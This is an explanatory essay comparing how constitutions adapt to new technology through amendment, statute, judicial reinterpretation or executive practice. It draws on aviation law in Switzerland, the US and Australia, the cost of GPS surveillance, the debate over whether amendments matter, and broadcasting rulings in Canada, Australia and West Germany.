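# Constitutional Amendment or Reinterpretation: How Constitutions Respond to Transformative Technology

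## By what routes does a constitution change, and why does new technology force a choice?

A constitution is the set of basic rules that creates a country's government, divides power among its parts and limits what it may do to people. Most democracies keep these rules in a written text, and most make that text harder to change than ordinary law, which lawyers call entrenchment. In Australia, for instance, a change to the text needs a bill in Parliament and then a referendum that wins both a national majority and a majority in at least four of the six states. Eight of the first 42 proposals passed, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Referendum Background*, and another five won the national vote but not enough states.

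Entrenchment makes a constitution hard to update when new technology appears. The drafters of the Australian constitution worked in the 1890s, before the Wright brothers flew, and wrote nothing about aircraft. By 1920 aviation needed rules about who could fly and in what sort of machine, and someone had to have the power to make them. Broadcasting, nuclear energy and computers later raised the same difficulty elsewhere.

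A country in that position has four routes, which it can combine. Aviation is a useful example because three federal countries had to deal with it within a few years of one another and did so differently.

### The four routes

Formal amendment changes a constitution's text through the special procedure the constitution prescribes. Switzerland did this on 22 May 1921, when voters approved a one-sentence article that only makes legislation on air navigation a federal matter (text in Swissvotes 1921). Such an article is a framework clause, a short constitutional provision that states a principle or grants a power and leaves the detail to ordinary law. *Regelung des Strassen- und Luftverkehrs als erdauerte neue Bundeskompetenzen* (Bolliger 2010) reports that 62.2 percent of voters were in favour, as were 18 cantons and five half-cantons. The Swiss government had first asked for the power in 1910.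 Most of the eleven-year delay seems to have been due to a road-traffic article that the government proposed at the same time. The upper house, worried about the cantons' rights, three times narrowly declined to take the matter up.

Ordinary law is legislation that a normal majority can pass and a later one can repeal. The United States used it for aviation. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926 and replaced most of it with a broader statute in 1938, basing both on its eighteenth-century power to regulate commerce "among the several states". This approach was less certain to prevail than it looks now. Six months after the Swiss vote, Aviation Week (1921) ran a headline calling the "Theory of Necessity of Constitutional Amendment Fallacious", which suggests that the theory had supporters. Rhyne's *Federal, State and Local Jurisdiction over Civil Aviation*, a survey from the mid-1940s,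 reports that some lawyers wanted to base federal air law on the power to make treaties, and others on the power over shipping. As late as 1935, a federal commission recommended an amendment if the states did not pass uniform laws within a reasonable time.

Reinterpretation is a change in what courts (usually) or other authorities hold the constitution to require, while its text stays the same. Australia's constitution, for example, gives parliament power over "naval and military defence" without mentioning air forces. Australia nonetheless has an air force, because the accepted reading of the phrase is broad enough to include one (Australian Constitution Centre, *Aviation*, 2023). *No Amendment?* (Orth, Gava and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "informal amendment" for reinterpretation by judges, whose choices about meaning have the effect of changing the text.

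Executive practice is a settled way of using power that a government adopts without a new law, ruling or amendment. American police, for example, began using GPS trackers in reliance on older rulings about following cars. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) reports that the FBI had about 3,000 trackers in use across the country when the Supreme Court held in 2012 that attaching one to a suspect's car is a search, and that the Bureau then had to get warrants for them or switch them off. In Britain, which has no single constitutional text, much of the constitution consists of habits of government. Orth and colleagues cite the jurist A. V. Dicey, who distinguished the rules that courts enforce from the "conventions, understandings, habits, or practices" that they do not.

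### Cases on the border, and Jellinek's distinction

The American air statutes are a borderline case between ordinary legislation and constitutional reinterpretation. The 1938 Act covered any flight that might endanger interstate traffic, and regulators applied it to every pilot and aircraft in the country. Federal courts upheld the rules in the only two challenges decided by the time Rhyne wrote, and in one of them penalised a man for a flight wholly inside one state. The Act was an ordinary statute, but it could reach that far only because judges agreed that commerce among the states could include a flight that never crossed a state line.

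Australian judges had heard much the same argument a few years earlier and rejected it. Australia had joined an international convention on air navigation in 1919, and the state premiers had agreed to hand over their power to regulate aviation. The federal parliament passed an Air Navigation Act in 1920 expecting them to do so, but only Tasmania did. When the government suspended the licence of a pilot named Henry Goya Henry, he flew under the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and when it prosecuted him, he challenged the law. The High Court found for him in 1936. It held that the regulations went too far beyond the convention's terms to count as carrying it out, and that the federal power over interstate trade did not extend to flights within a state merely because all aircraft share the same airspace. The Chief Justice thought politicians would have to resolve the problem by cooperating.

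The government tried formal amendment instead. MoAD's *1937*, a page from the Museum of Australian Democracy, reports that 53.56 percent of voters approved the proposal in March 1937, but it failed because only two states did. All the states then passed laws adopting the federal regulations. Since then, new treaties and broader court readings of existing powers have given the federal parliament the authority that the referendum failed to give it. The constitution's text on aviation has never changed. State legislation solved the practical problem first and reinterpretation later solved the legal one, so it would be wrong to classify the case under a single route.

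The German public lawyer Georg Jellinek distinguished two kinds of constitutional change in 1906, when there was hardly any air law. Spadafora (2015), in *Georg Jellinek on Values and Objectivity in the Legal and Political Sciences*, places him among the theorists who made German public law more rigorous around 1900. In his 1906 treatise, extracts of which appear in English in Jacobson and Schlink's *Weimar*, Jellinek defined constitutional amendment as a change of the text "through a purposeful act of will". In constitutional transformation, facts change the constitution while its text stays formally the same, and nobody need intend the change or even notice it.

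Jellinek's concept of transformation covers more than reinterpretation by courts. A legislature transforms the constitution when it passes a statute based on a new understanding of an elastic phrase, and a government does so when it acts on one. If parliament and government share a mistaken understanding and no court can review them, he saw no practical way to stop them, and a mistake repeated often enough becomes the constitution. He doubted that letting judges strike down statutes, as in America, was much of a remedy. By his count, the Supreme Court had struck down acts of Congress only 21 times in the century to 1889. He thought judges tend to give way to the political necessity that moved the legislature. The legislature discovers powers that had been "slumbering" in the text, and the judges confirm them. He believed this explained why Americans amended their constitution so rarely.

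He also argued that every constitution has gaps, because drafters cannot write rules for events that no one can predict. Some gaps appear only after a long time and cannot be closed by the usual methods of interpretation and analogy, and for these he considered amendment the most certain remedy. The Australian case partly supports him. The gap was real and judges at first refused to fill it, but the proposed amendment failed and interpretation eventually filled the gap. The case fits less well with his bleakest claim, that legal rules cannot control who holds power in a state, because in 1937 the leaders of all the main federal parties wanted national air law and the double-majority requirement stopped them. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) is more moderate, holding that interpretation may often have a greater effect than a change of text but that formal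 amendment remains an essential means of change.

### Legitimacy and flexibility

Even when several routes lead to the same result, it matters which one a country takes, partly because of legitimacy, which is acceptance of a change as binding because those entitled to make it did so by a recognised procedure. The Robert Menzies Institute's *1937 referendum* accuses the High Court of having "defied the expressed will of the Australian people", or at least the will of four states, over aviation. The accusation has some merit, because in 1944 Australians voted down a package of 14 new federal powers that included air transport, this time with a national majority against it. But a vote on 14 powers at once is poor evidence of what voters thought about any one of them, and in 1937 more Australians had voted for the aviation power than against it.

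Kay, in *Updating the Constitution*, makes the complaint about the United States as a whole. He argues that its judges have rescued the country from an eighteenth-century text that no longer suits it, but by a method he calls "irregular, unpredictable, and devoid of the sanction of the 'people'". He does not present amendment as an easy alternative. In 1789 a proposed amendment needed 44 votes in the House of Representatives and ten state legislatures; it now needs 290 and 38, although the wording of the amendment clause has not changed.

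The other consideration is flexibility, the ability to respond quickly and to correct the response if it proves wrong. William MacCracken, the first head of federal air regulation in the United States, had helped draft the 1926 Act. He defended the wide discretion it gave officials because, without it, the rules could not "keep pace with the development of this new art" (quoted in Legal History Blog, 2022). An office given discretion by statute can issue a new rule in weeks, whereas an amendment can take a decade, and repealing a bad one means repeating the whole procedure.

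James Madison, defending the American amendment procedure in the 1780s, wanted to avoid both a constitution so easy to change that it gives no stability and one so hard to change that its faults become permanent. A sunset clause, under which a rule lapses on a set date unless someone renews it, provides some stability and some flexibility. The new powers in the Australian package of 1944, for example, were to last five years. Thomas Jefferson wanted all laws, including constitutions, to lapse this way, and suggested a term of 19 years. Madison replied that a government which had to win fresh approval at a fixed date might find itself without a constitution for a while, and that the uncertainty would discourage steady work and favour the cunning.

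### Competence, rights and structure

Aircraft raised more than one constitutional question, and the distinction matters because a country may settle each by a different route.

A competence question is about which level or branch of government may regulate something, as in Henry's case and the Swiss vote. A rights question is about what government may not do to people, or must do for them. One example is whether a police officer in an aircraft may look down into a yard without a warrant. The New Atlantis' *Technology and the Constitution*, an essay on how judges committed to original meaning cope with new inventions, points out that looking at what lies open to public view did not originally count as a search. Flight has put much more on view, such as the inside of a roofless building.

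Structure questions concern how offices are filled, controlled and kept working. MacCracken's discretion raised one. Some aviation lawyers argued that the 1926 Act already allowed the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, to limit the number of airlines to protect established ones from small competitors. The lawyers disagreed about how much power a loosely worded statute had given one official. Nobody in the dispute doubted that the federal government could regulate aviation, and no one's privacy was at stake.

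Courts sometimes have to address two of these questions at once, as the German constitutional court did in its judgment on television. An answer to one question can be useless for another. For example, the Swiss article settled who makes air law, but it doesn't help a person with a police aircraft overhead.

### How a technology unsettles a text that nobody has changed

New technology most plainly forces a choice when it creates an activity that the constitution gave nobody power over. This affects federations most, because their constitutions list the central government's powers, and the list may not cover the new activity.

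An invention can also make an old word ambiguous. The American Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable "searches". In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police in the street had pointed a thermal imager at a house to detect heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The government argued that this was not a search because no officer had gone in. The Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they use such a device to learn what they could otherwise have learned only by entering the home, at least while the technology "is not in general public use". That condition is awkward because it suggests that protection could shrink as the device becomes more common.

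People can also disagree about whether a word has become ambiguous at all. In *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), a six-year-old testified against her alleged abuser by one-way closed-circuit television, although the Sixth Amendment gives the accused a right "to be confronted with" witnesses. The New Atlantis argues that the original meaning, a face-to-face meeting, was clear and that the technology simply tempted the judges to depart from it. The majority thought the oath, cross-examination and the chance to watch the child's demeanour were enough.

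The remaining way is the hardest to spot. A technology can remove a practical limit, such as cost or a shortage of staff, that restrained government although no rule did. The constitution's words keep their meaning but apply to far more than before. Something close to this has happened to the division of power in the United States. Kay observes that a short list of federal powers made sense when technology and geography left most governing to the states anyway. But in *United States v. Kammersell* (1999), which The New Atlantis describes, a nineteen-year-old in one Utah town sent a fake bomb threat by instant message to his girlfriend's workplace in the next town, hoping to get her out of work. Because the provider routed all its messages through a server in Virginia, the prank was a threat "in interstate commerce" and therefore a federal crime. By the same reasoning, almost any message between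 neighbours would fall under federal jurisdiction.

### The price of following someone

Surveillance is the clearest example of the loss of a practical limit, because the loss can be measured in money. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in the 2012 GPS case that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani supplied some for the cost of surveillance.

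The calculation starts with the cost of an FBI agent, which is about $131,000 in salary, benefits and extra pay for 2,600 working hours a year, or roughly $50 an hour. A suspect will soon notice a single agent following on foot, so covert work takes a team of five around the target and costs $250 an hour. Putting each of the five in a car raises the total to $275 an hour. A radio "beeper" hidden in the suspect's car cuts the team to two agents in one vehicle. With a GPS device, nobody has to follow the suspect. Two agents spend an hour fitting it and an hour removing it, which costs $200 in agent time, and the tracking service charges about $40 a month. That works out to $10 an hour if the device is used for one day and 36 cents an hour if it is used for 28 days. If the police track a phone instead, they don't have to install a device and can pay the carrier for the phone's location records.

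| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50.00 | $50.00 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot, covert | $250.00 | $250.00 | $168,000 |
| One car, two agents | $105.00 | $105.00 | $70,560 |
| Five cars, covert | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| One car with a beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 |
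| Phone location, AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location, T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location, Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Technology can change a rule's effect even when its wording stays the same. Supreme Court decisions of the 1980s had indicated that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in their movements on public roads, so police could follow a car there without a warrant. A police force with $1 million to spend on following people for 28 days each could follow five with covert teams in cars, about 4,200 with GPS devices, or about 33,000 with the cheapest phone records. The same rule that once permitted surveillance of a few serious suspects, whom the police had to choose with care, would then permit surveillance of a fair-sized town.

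The FBI's 3,000 trackers are a real example of this. Covertly following that many people with five agents each would take 15,000 agents at any one moment, more than the 13,785 the Bureau had. If agents worked the 50-hour week used for the salary figure, round-the-clock surveillance would take more than 50,000.

Bankston and Soltani describe these as back-of-the-envelope estimates. The figures cover only the extra cost of each investigation, not the purchase of equipment, and the phone companies' charges date from 2009. The most important omission is probably the cost of reading what the devices record, because 4,200 trackers produce far more data than a handful of detectives can go through. Staff time therefore preserved some of the old practical limit. Still, the estimated cost of using five cars for 28 days is 770 times that of using a GPS device, and no plausible correction to the hourly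 rates would close that gap.

State capacity is a government's practical ability to find out, decide, administer and enforce. Cheap tracking greatly increased the ability to find out, without any new grant of power. A technology can therefore force a choice on a country that would rather not make one. When aircraft appeared, no one had power over them, so government could do too little if the text was left alone. With GPS, leaving everything alone meant that government could do hundreds of times more tracking than before, though no voter or legislator had agreed to it.

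Bankston and Soltani draw on two law professors' ideas about how to respond. Harry Surden calls the old costs "structural" privacy rights and urges policymakers to replace them with protections in ordinary law as they disappear. Orin Kerr argues that courts already reinterpret the Fourth Amendment to keep the balance between police and criminals roughly where it was, tightening it when technology strengthens the police and loosening it when technology helps criminals. Bankston and Soltani propose that courts find an invasion of a reasonable expectation of privacy whenever a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. Under this test, using a beeper would not be an invasion, because it is only about two and a half times cheaper than following someone with five cars, but GPS tracking would be, because it is far more than ten times cheaper.

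One objection is that the rule punishes the police for being efficient. Its proponents reply that they welcome better policing, but not a radical jump in police power without new legal limits. That seems right, but they do not address gradual change. The rule compares each technique with the previous generation of technology (GPS with beepers, for example), so two successive fivefold falls in cost would make surveillance 25 times cheaper without ever triggering it.

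## Do formal amendments change what courts and legislatures would not have changed anyway?

Switzerland amended its constitution to get national air law, but the United States and Australia got it without an amendment. David Strauss (2001) argued in *The irrelevance of constitutional amendments* that most of American constitutional history has followed the same pattern, and that the country's constitutional order "would look little different if a formal amendment process did not exist".

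Strauss accepts that 27 amendments have changed the Constitution's text. His claim is about how the country is governed in practice, and he limits it to the period after the republic's first few decades. His explanation starts from Article V, which sets out the amendment procedure. Usually, two-thirds of each house of Congress must propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states must ratify it, so thirteen of the fifty states can block one. Strauss reasons that a nation must adapt to survive and will find other ways to do so if formal amendment is nearly impossible.

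### Strauss's evidence

In *Article V*, a pair of short essays, Rappaport and Strauss debate the thesis. Strauss gives four kinds of examples, starting with large changes that came without any amendment. The federal government did little in the early republic, and its laws now affect every part of life. Strauss argues that this change was enormous and that no amendment caused it, even if, as some people reply, the Constitution allowed a powerful federal government all along. The role of presidential electors also changed without an amendment. The founders expected electors to use their own judgement, but they now vote automatically for whoever won their state.

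In other cases an amendment failed and the law changed anyway. The Supreme Court struck down two federal laws against child labour, in 1918 and 1922. In 1924 Congress proposed the Child Labor Amendment, which would have given it power over the labour of anyone under eighteen. Only 28 of the necessary 36 states ratified it. Congress still put new limits on child labour into a 1938 statute on wages and hours. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Court upheld that statute and overruled its 1918 decision. The amendment is technically still before the states because Congress set no deadline for ratification, but it is no longer needed.

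Strauss's favourite example is the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have forbidden government to deny equal rights on account of sex. Congress approved it in 1972, but too few states ratified it. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court read other clauses of the Constitution as forbidding sex discrimination, and Strauss finds it hard to name any way the law would differ if the amendment had been ratified.

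Some amendments had little effect for decades after they passed. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbids racial discrimination in voting, but officials in much of the country illegally kept Black citizens from the polls until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The Fourteenth, ratified in 1868, guaranteed equal treatment more generally, and it too had little effect for decades.

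Finally, some amendments confirmed a change that had already happened. The Seventeenth moved the choice of senators from state legislatures to voters, but by then most states had found ways to let voters choose. Several held a nonbinding popular vote and printed a disparaging label on the ballot beside the name of any state legislator who had not pledged to follow the result.

Strauss makes exceptions for the earliest amendments, such as the Bill of Rights and the Twelfth, which corrected the method of electing presidents and vice presidents. He also accepts that some later ones, like the Twenty-fifth on presidential disability, usefully settle procedural matters.

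One difficulty with the argument that formal amendments are irrelevant is that it can be used to explain away almost any amendment. As Griffin reconstructs it in *Informal Constitutional Change and the “Irrelevance” of Formal Amendments*, if supporters can win the large majorities Article V requires, society must already be changing, so the amendment only confirms the change. If they win without broad social support, opponents will evade the amendment. On this reasoning, no amendment could count as a cause. A fairer test is to ask, case by case, what would have happened without the amendment, and how soon.

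### Why an unnecessary amendment can still matter

Denning and Vile (2002), in *The Relevance of Constitutional Amendments*, agree with Strauss that amendments are often neither necessary nor sufficient for constitutional change, but deny that this makes them irrelevant. They add that he plays down the few benefits he concedes and overlooks several others. They are right that irrelevance does not follow. A seat belt is neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a car crash, but it still improves the odds. Strauss needs to show that amendments make little difference to whether a change happens, when it happens and what it contains.

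Strauss has most trouble showing this for the abolition of slavery. He argued that the Thirteenth Amendment merely hastened the end of slavery "in a few border states by a few years", because the war and Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation had already largely ended it. Griffin thinks the historian James Oakes has refuted this. Before the war, nearly everyone on both sides of the dispute agreed that the Constitution barred the federal government from interfering with slavery in the states. The Proclamation freed people but left state slavery laws in force, and it rested on war powers that would end with the war. Oakes estimates that no more than 15 percent of the South's four million slaves were free in practice when the fighting stopped. Republicans feared that the southern states would re-enslave even those already freed.

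Strauss could still argue that the Union army, not the amendment, made abolition possible. That is partly right, but an army cannot permanently repeal a state's property law, and no court of the time would have found abolition in the existing text. Reinterpretation requires some disagreement about what the text means, and on this point there was almost none. Exact numbers are also hard to reach through reinterpretation. Rappaport lists the two-term limit on presidents among the significant changes made by amendment, and it is hard to imagine which clause a judge could have reinterpreted to produce it.

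Strauss's examples also depend on older amendments more than he admits. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act using its power under the Fifteenth Amendment, which officials had evaded for 95 years. The Court relied mainly on the Fourteenth in the rulings that made the Equal Rights Amendment seem unnecessary. Strauss could reply that judges who want a result can often find another clause. The Fourteenth Amendment's equality clause does not apply to Washington, D.C., so when the Court struck down school segregation there in 1954, it used the Fifth Amendment's general guarantee of "due process of law". But the Fifth Amendment binds only the federal government, and most segregated schools belonged to the states.

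Rappaport, an originalist (someone who thinks the Constitution's original meaning should bind judges), makes a different objection. He argues that the Supreme Court often acts before broad agreement on an amendment has time to form. Once the Court has made the change, nobody has a reason to keep campaigning for an amendment. He thinks Americans in the 1930s would have supported an amendment giving the federal government more power over the economy, but that the need for wide agreement would probably have made the grant smaller than what the Court eventually allowed. If so, the choice between amendment and reinterpretation affected how much power the government gained. This is a guess about a campaign that never took place, but a reasonable one, because sponsors who need 36 states usually have to compromise.

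In his 2010 lecture *Clashing Visions of a “Living” Constitution*, Van Alstyne describes how judicial reinterpretation can reinforce itself. The more freely courts reread old clauses, the less people need new ones, and the more they fear adding text because they cannot predict what judges will do with it. Amendments then become rarer, and even conscientious judges feel pressed to make the changes themselves. Van Alstyne believes this fear helped defeat the Equal Rights Amendment. Within two and a half years, 34 of the 38 necessary states had ratified it. Then its opponents, led by Phyllis Schlafly, persuaded enough people that the Court would use it to bring in such things as same-sex marriage and women in combat. Van Alstyne offers no polling to show that this fear mattered, and both changes have since happened without the amendment, which gives some support to Strauss's argument.

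The same episode also provides some evidence against him, because the failed amendment may have slowed the judicial change that replaced it. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), four justices, one short of a majority, wanted to treat legal distinctions by sex as strictly as distinctions by race. Three others agreed that the law in question was invalid but declined to go further, partly because the states were still considering the Equal Rights Amendment and they did not want to pre-empt that decision. The Court later settled on a somewhat weaker test for sex than for race.

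### Ackerman's unwritten amendments

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, agrees with Strauss that the great changes of the twentieth century bypassed Article V. But while Strauss describes a slow evolution through precedents and traditions, without any single deliberate decision by the people, Ackerman believes that the people did decide, and that their decisions count as amendments although nobody wrote them into the text. According to Barnett (2014), Ackerman identifies two such amendments in the twentieth century, one during the New Deal of the 1930s and 1940s, when Franklin Roosevelt's government took charge of much of the economy, and one during the civil rights era of the 1950s and 1960s.

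Van Alstyne, who dislikes the theory, describes how such an amendment is supposed to happen. A crisis draws the country's attention to a constitutional question. A president openly seeks to change constitutional law, partly by choosing judges, and voters keep reelecting that president. The Senate confirms the new judges, and the reshaped Court adopts the change. Later courts are then supposed to treat the change as they would a written amendment and not overturn it. Roosevelt fits this description fairly well. Congress rejected his plan to add justices to the Court, but by Rappaport's count he eventually appointed eight of the nine.

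The main objection is that voters did not know they were amending the Constitution. Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments* points out that American schools teach Article V as the only way to change the Constitution, so voters were probably unaware of Ackerman's alternative. People voted for Roosevelt for many reasons, so a landslide does not show how many wanted a new reading of the commerce power.

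An unwritten amendment also has no text of its own for courts to apply. It consists of statutes passed for the circumstances of their time and judgments about those statutes, and it is unclear how they should bind a court ruling on a new statute decades later. *From Democratic Dualism to Political Realism* (1999), a review of Ackerman's history, accepts that unconventional methods changed the accepted meaning of the Constitution in the periods he studied, but finds no adequate theory of why those events should have legal force afterwards.

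These objections damage the claim that the New Deal was an amendment more than they damage Ackerman's history. That history corrects the impression, which the child labour story can give, that the Court simply changed its mind between 1918 and 1941. By 1941, Roosevelt had won three elections and appointed most of the sitting justices. Supporters of the failed amendment achieved its aim by another political route, which took 17 years.

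### Roads, canals and aircraft

Americans had twice believed they needed an amendment for a new means of transport. In 1817 Congress passed a bill to spend the government's income from the new national bank on roads and canals, and President James Madison vetoed it. Madison favoured building them, but he could not find a power to do so among those the Constitution gives to Congress, and he thought stretching the commerce power to cover them would go beyond the ordinary meaning of the words. He recommended an amendment.

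The amendment was never adopted. New York began the Erie Canal that year at its own expense. Congress paid for surveys from 1824 and helped particular projects, while later presidents vetoed others, partly on constitutional grounds. In *Wilson v. Shaw* (1907), a case about the Panama Canal, the Supreme Court treated Congress's power to build interstate highways as established and based it on the commerce clause, which Madison had thought too narrow.

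The result supports Strauss, but it took 90 years. An amendment in the 1820s might have produced a national network before the railways made most canals obsolete. It might also have made little difference, because many who objected to the power also objected to the spending and could have voted down each project. The case is also a borderline test of Strauss's thesis, since he exempts the first few decades of the republic and Madison's veto came only 28 years after the new government began work.

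Aviation is better evidence. It raised two separate legal doubts, and people proposed an amendment for each.

One doubt concerned property, because an old maxim held that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it up to the heavens. Every flight would then be a trespass against thousands of landowners. *Civil Aviation* (Binzer, 1945) reports a proposal for an amendment in which the people would give up their rights in the airspace and let aircraft pass. Compulsory purchase of air routes would not have worked, because bad weather often forced pilots off their planned course.

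Courts had only ever enforced the maxim close to the ground, as in a 1906 New York case about a telephone wire strung 20 or 30 feet above someone's land. Lawyers then limited it at greater heights without changing the Constitution, in two steps described in *Aviation, 1903-1948* (DRE, 2022). In 1922 the American Bar Association approved a model state law that permitted flight over private land unless it was low enough to interfere with the owner's existing use. A Minnesota trial judge reached the same result in 1923 without a statute, reasoning that the maxim came from an age when nobody thought the upper air could be of practical use.

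The other doubt was about federal power. In 1911 Judge Simeon Baldwin asked the bar association to endorse letting the states regulate local flights and having Congress use its commerce power to regulate flights between states. A committee declined because it thought air commerce was not yet a matter of general interest. By 1919 a conference of bar delegates preferred to base federal law on admiralty, the law of shipping. According to a book review in Mises Daily, the association's aviation committee concluded that Congress had no authority to regulate aviation nationwide and called for an amendment. William MacCracken had chaired the association's committee on air law since 1920, and the FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* names him as the primary architect of the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The two committees appear to be the same. If so, MacCracken chaired the committee that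 wanted an amendment and then designed the statute that made it unnecessary.

The U.S. Congress drafted the *Air Commerce Act* (1926) cautiously, defining "air commerce" as carrying people or goods for hire, flying to further a business, or moving an aircraft to where a business would use it. The definition excluded private owners flying for pleasure. Congress began with the flights that most obviously counted as commerce, and did not make the broader claim of the 1938 Act until the industry was much larger.

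This is close to what Strauss would predict. Lawyers thought the text had a gap, Congress legislated anyway, judges accepted this, and the country got national regulation without an amendment. An amendment would mainly have brought certainty sooner, since official doubts lasted into the 1930s. The canals probably turned out differently because Madison held the veto and read the commerce clause narrowly, whereas by 1926 Congress had been regulating railways under that clause for almost forty years, and President Coolidge signed the bill.

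### How far the thesis travels

Strauss's explanation depends on how hard the American Constitution is to amend, so it gives little reason to expect the same pattern where amendment is easy. The United States is close to an extreme case. *The World’s Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* argues that every current proposal to amend the Constitution is doomed for now. Proposals fail mainly in Congress. The states have ratified 27 of the 33 amendments that Congress has sent them, according to an essay in Law & Liberty.

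The American states have amendment procedures that are easier to use than the federal one. *Amendment*, a comment on the historian Jill Lepore's work, notes that most state constitutions put amendments to a referendum and that more than a third let voters propose them. Where voters can change the text themselves, judges and legislators have less reason to make the change for them, and voters can also overrule a judge's reading. Strauss wrote about the federal Constitution, and extending his conclusion even to California would require more evidence.

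Among foreign examples, Australia fits his argument best, because its parliament now has the aviation power that two referendums failed to give it. But its High Court at first refused to recognize that power, and the country had to rely on state laws in the meantime. A difficult amendment procedure creates pressure for change by other means, but it doesn't determine when judges will accept that change.

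Switzerland is hard to reconcile with Strauss's argument. Its government waited eleven years for a constitutional article on aviation, although Swiss courts could not have struck down a federal statute passed without one. Strauss could reply that the 1921 vote only confirmed a consensus, and the comfortable majority gives that some support. But the consensus had no legal effect until the vote, because Swiss politicians treated the missing text as a real limit on what they could do.

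## Why did some countries amend their constitutions for broadcasting while others relied on courts?

When regular radio broadcasts began in the early 1920s, most federal constitutions already gave the central government power over the post and often the telegraph, so lawyers had a basis for regulating radio that they lacked for aircraft. A transmitter is recognisably a kind of telegraph, but a radio programme is closer to a newspaper or a concert, and in many federations those were outside the central government's powers. Broadcasting also raised a rights question, because if there is room on the air for only a few stations, whoever grants the licences influences what everyone hears.

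### Stretching the word "telegraph"

Canada's constitution of 1867 gave the federal parliament power over telegraphs connecting one province with another. Quebec argued that this did not cover broadcasting. In the Radio Reference of 1932, the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, ruled against Quebec. It relied partly on the telegraph clause and partly on the federal parliament's power over matters not assigned to the provinces, since nobody in 1867 had foreseen that Canada would sign radio treaties in its own right. Quebec had hoped to keep control of at least the receiving sets, as property inside the province. The judges answered that a receiver is useless without a transmitter, so the same legislature had to control both. A court ruling was easier and quicker than an amendment, which would have needed an Act of the British Parliament.

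Australia's parliament has power over "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services". In *R v Brislan* (1935), a prosecution for keeping a radio without a licence, the High Court held that broadcasting was a "like" service. Justice Owen Dixon dissented, reasoning that the listed services let one person communicate with another, while a broadcaster addresses an audience that cannot answer.

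A year later the same court decided Henry's case against the government, which led to the failed aviation referendum of 1937. The different outcomes seem to be due mostly to the constitution's text. The words "other like services" allowed judges to add to a list, but no clause on transport allowed them to add aircraft. If Dixon's view had prevailed, the government would have needed a referendum on radio too. That referendum could well have failed, since only Victoria and Queensland voted for the aviation power.

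### Adenauer's television company

West German judges refused to broaden the meaning of the Basic Law, the 1949 constitution, which gave the federation exclusive power over the "postal and telecommunications system". After the war, the Western occupying powers had taken the transmitters from the post office and given them to public corporations independent of government. By 1961 there were nine of these corporations, nearly all based on state law, and together they ran the country's only television channel.

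The federal chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, wanted a second channel under federal influence. A government bill provided for one, but parliament passed only the parts on two radio services, mainly for listeners abroad. In July 1960 he founded a company instead. The Federal Constitutional Court's *First Television Case* (1961) gives the sequence of events. Adenauer first discussed the company on 8 July with state premiers from his own party and its Bavarian sister party. The premiers of all parties met about it on 22 July and made counter-proposals. Adenauer replied that he would not postpone the founding, but his letter left Bonn on 24 July and arrived the next afternoon, after the founders had signed. The federation put up 12,000 marks of the capital. One of Adenauer's ministers, Fritz Schäffer, put up the other 11,000 as a trustee for the states, although they had not asked him to. No state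 joined, and a month later Schäffer handed his shares to the federation.

Hamburg and Hesse sued, and Lower Saxony and Bremen supported them. The judges started with the words "postal and telecommunications system". The federal government argued that the phrase came from older clauses on post and telegraph, that before 1933 the national authorities had used transmitter licences to impose conditions on programmes, and that broadcasting could not sensibly be divided.

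The Court divided power over broadcasting between the federation and the states. It held that "telecommunications" ordinarily means the technical business of sending signals, and that a broadcaster merely uses the equipment. Federal power therefore begins where the signal leaves the studio for the transmitter. The rest of the Basic Law supported this reading. The federation could pass only framework rules for the press and film, so exclusive federal power over broadcasting would be odd, and powers the text did not give the federation belonged to the states, especially those over culture. The clause's purpose did not require broader federal power either, since frequencies must be allotted nationally to stop stations from jamming one another, but programmes do not need national legislation.

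The court's historical reasoning is less secure. The judges discounted the practice before 1933 because the states had contested it and because official supervision of programmes had come close to censorship. They also relied on the drafters of 1948 and 1949, who had wanted the "cultural side" of broadcasting left to the states, but they admitted that the drafters never settled who should regulate its organisation. The wording alone did not decide the matter, since Austria's Constitutional Court had read a similar clause in 1954 as giving the federation the whole of broadcasting.

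The ruling also limited the states' powers. Hamburg had ratified a treaty that gave the regional broadcaster a monopoly on transmitters as well as programmes, and the Court struck down the part about transmitters.

The federal government also argued that it had only founded a private company and needed no particular power to do so. The judges replied that broadcasting had become a public task in Germany. When government takes on such a task, it performs a governmental function, whatever legal form it chooses, and these functions belong to the states unless the Basic Law provides otherwise. The judges also did not accept that the federal government gained this power because radio waves cross borders, because television cost more than one state could afford, or because the nation needed to present itself to its own people. The states could cooperate, as they already did on the first channel,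 and in a federation it is "a decisive difference" whether the states agree to something or the federal government can impose it.

The Court held that Adenauer's conduct of the negotiations was a separate breach of the constitution. It had already developed an unwritten duty of loyalty between the federation and the states, and it now extended this duty to their negotiations. The federal government may not negotiate only with state premiers of its own party, or respond to a counter-proposal by going ahead without agreement. This breach would have made the founding of the broadcaster unconstitutional even if the federation had held the power it claimed.

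The last part of the judgment has had the most lasting effect. Article 5 of the Basic Law guarantees, in a sentence that also covers the press, "freedom of reporting by means of broadcasts and film". The judges took this to protect broadcasting as an institution, because broadcasters help to form public opinion as well as convey it, through plays and comedy as much as through news. They reasoned that Germany had many newspapers of different leanings, so readers got variety without anyone arranging it. But there would be only a few broadcasters, because frequencies were scarce and television was extremely expensive, so the law had to secure variety in broadcasting.

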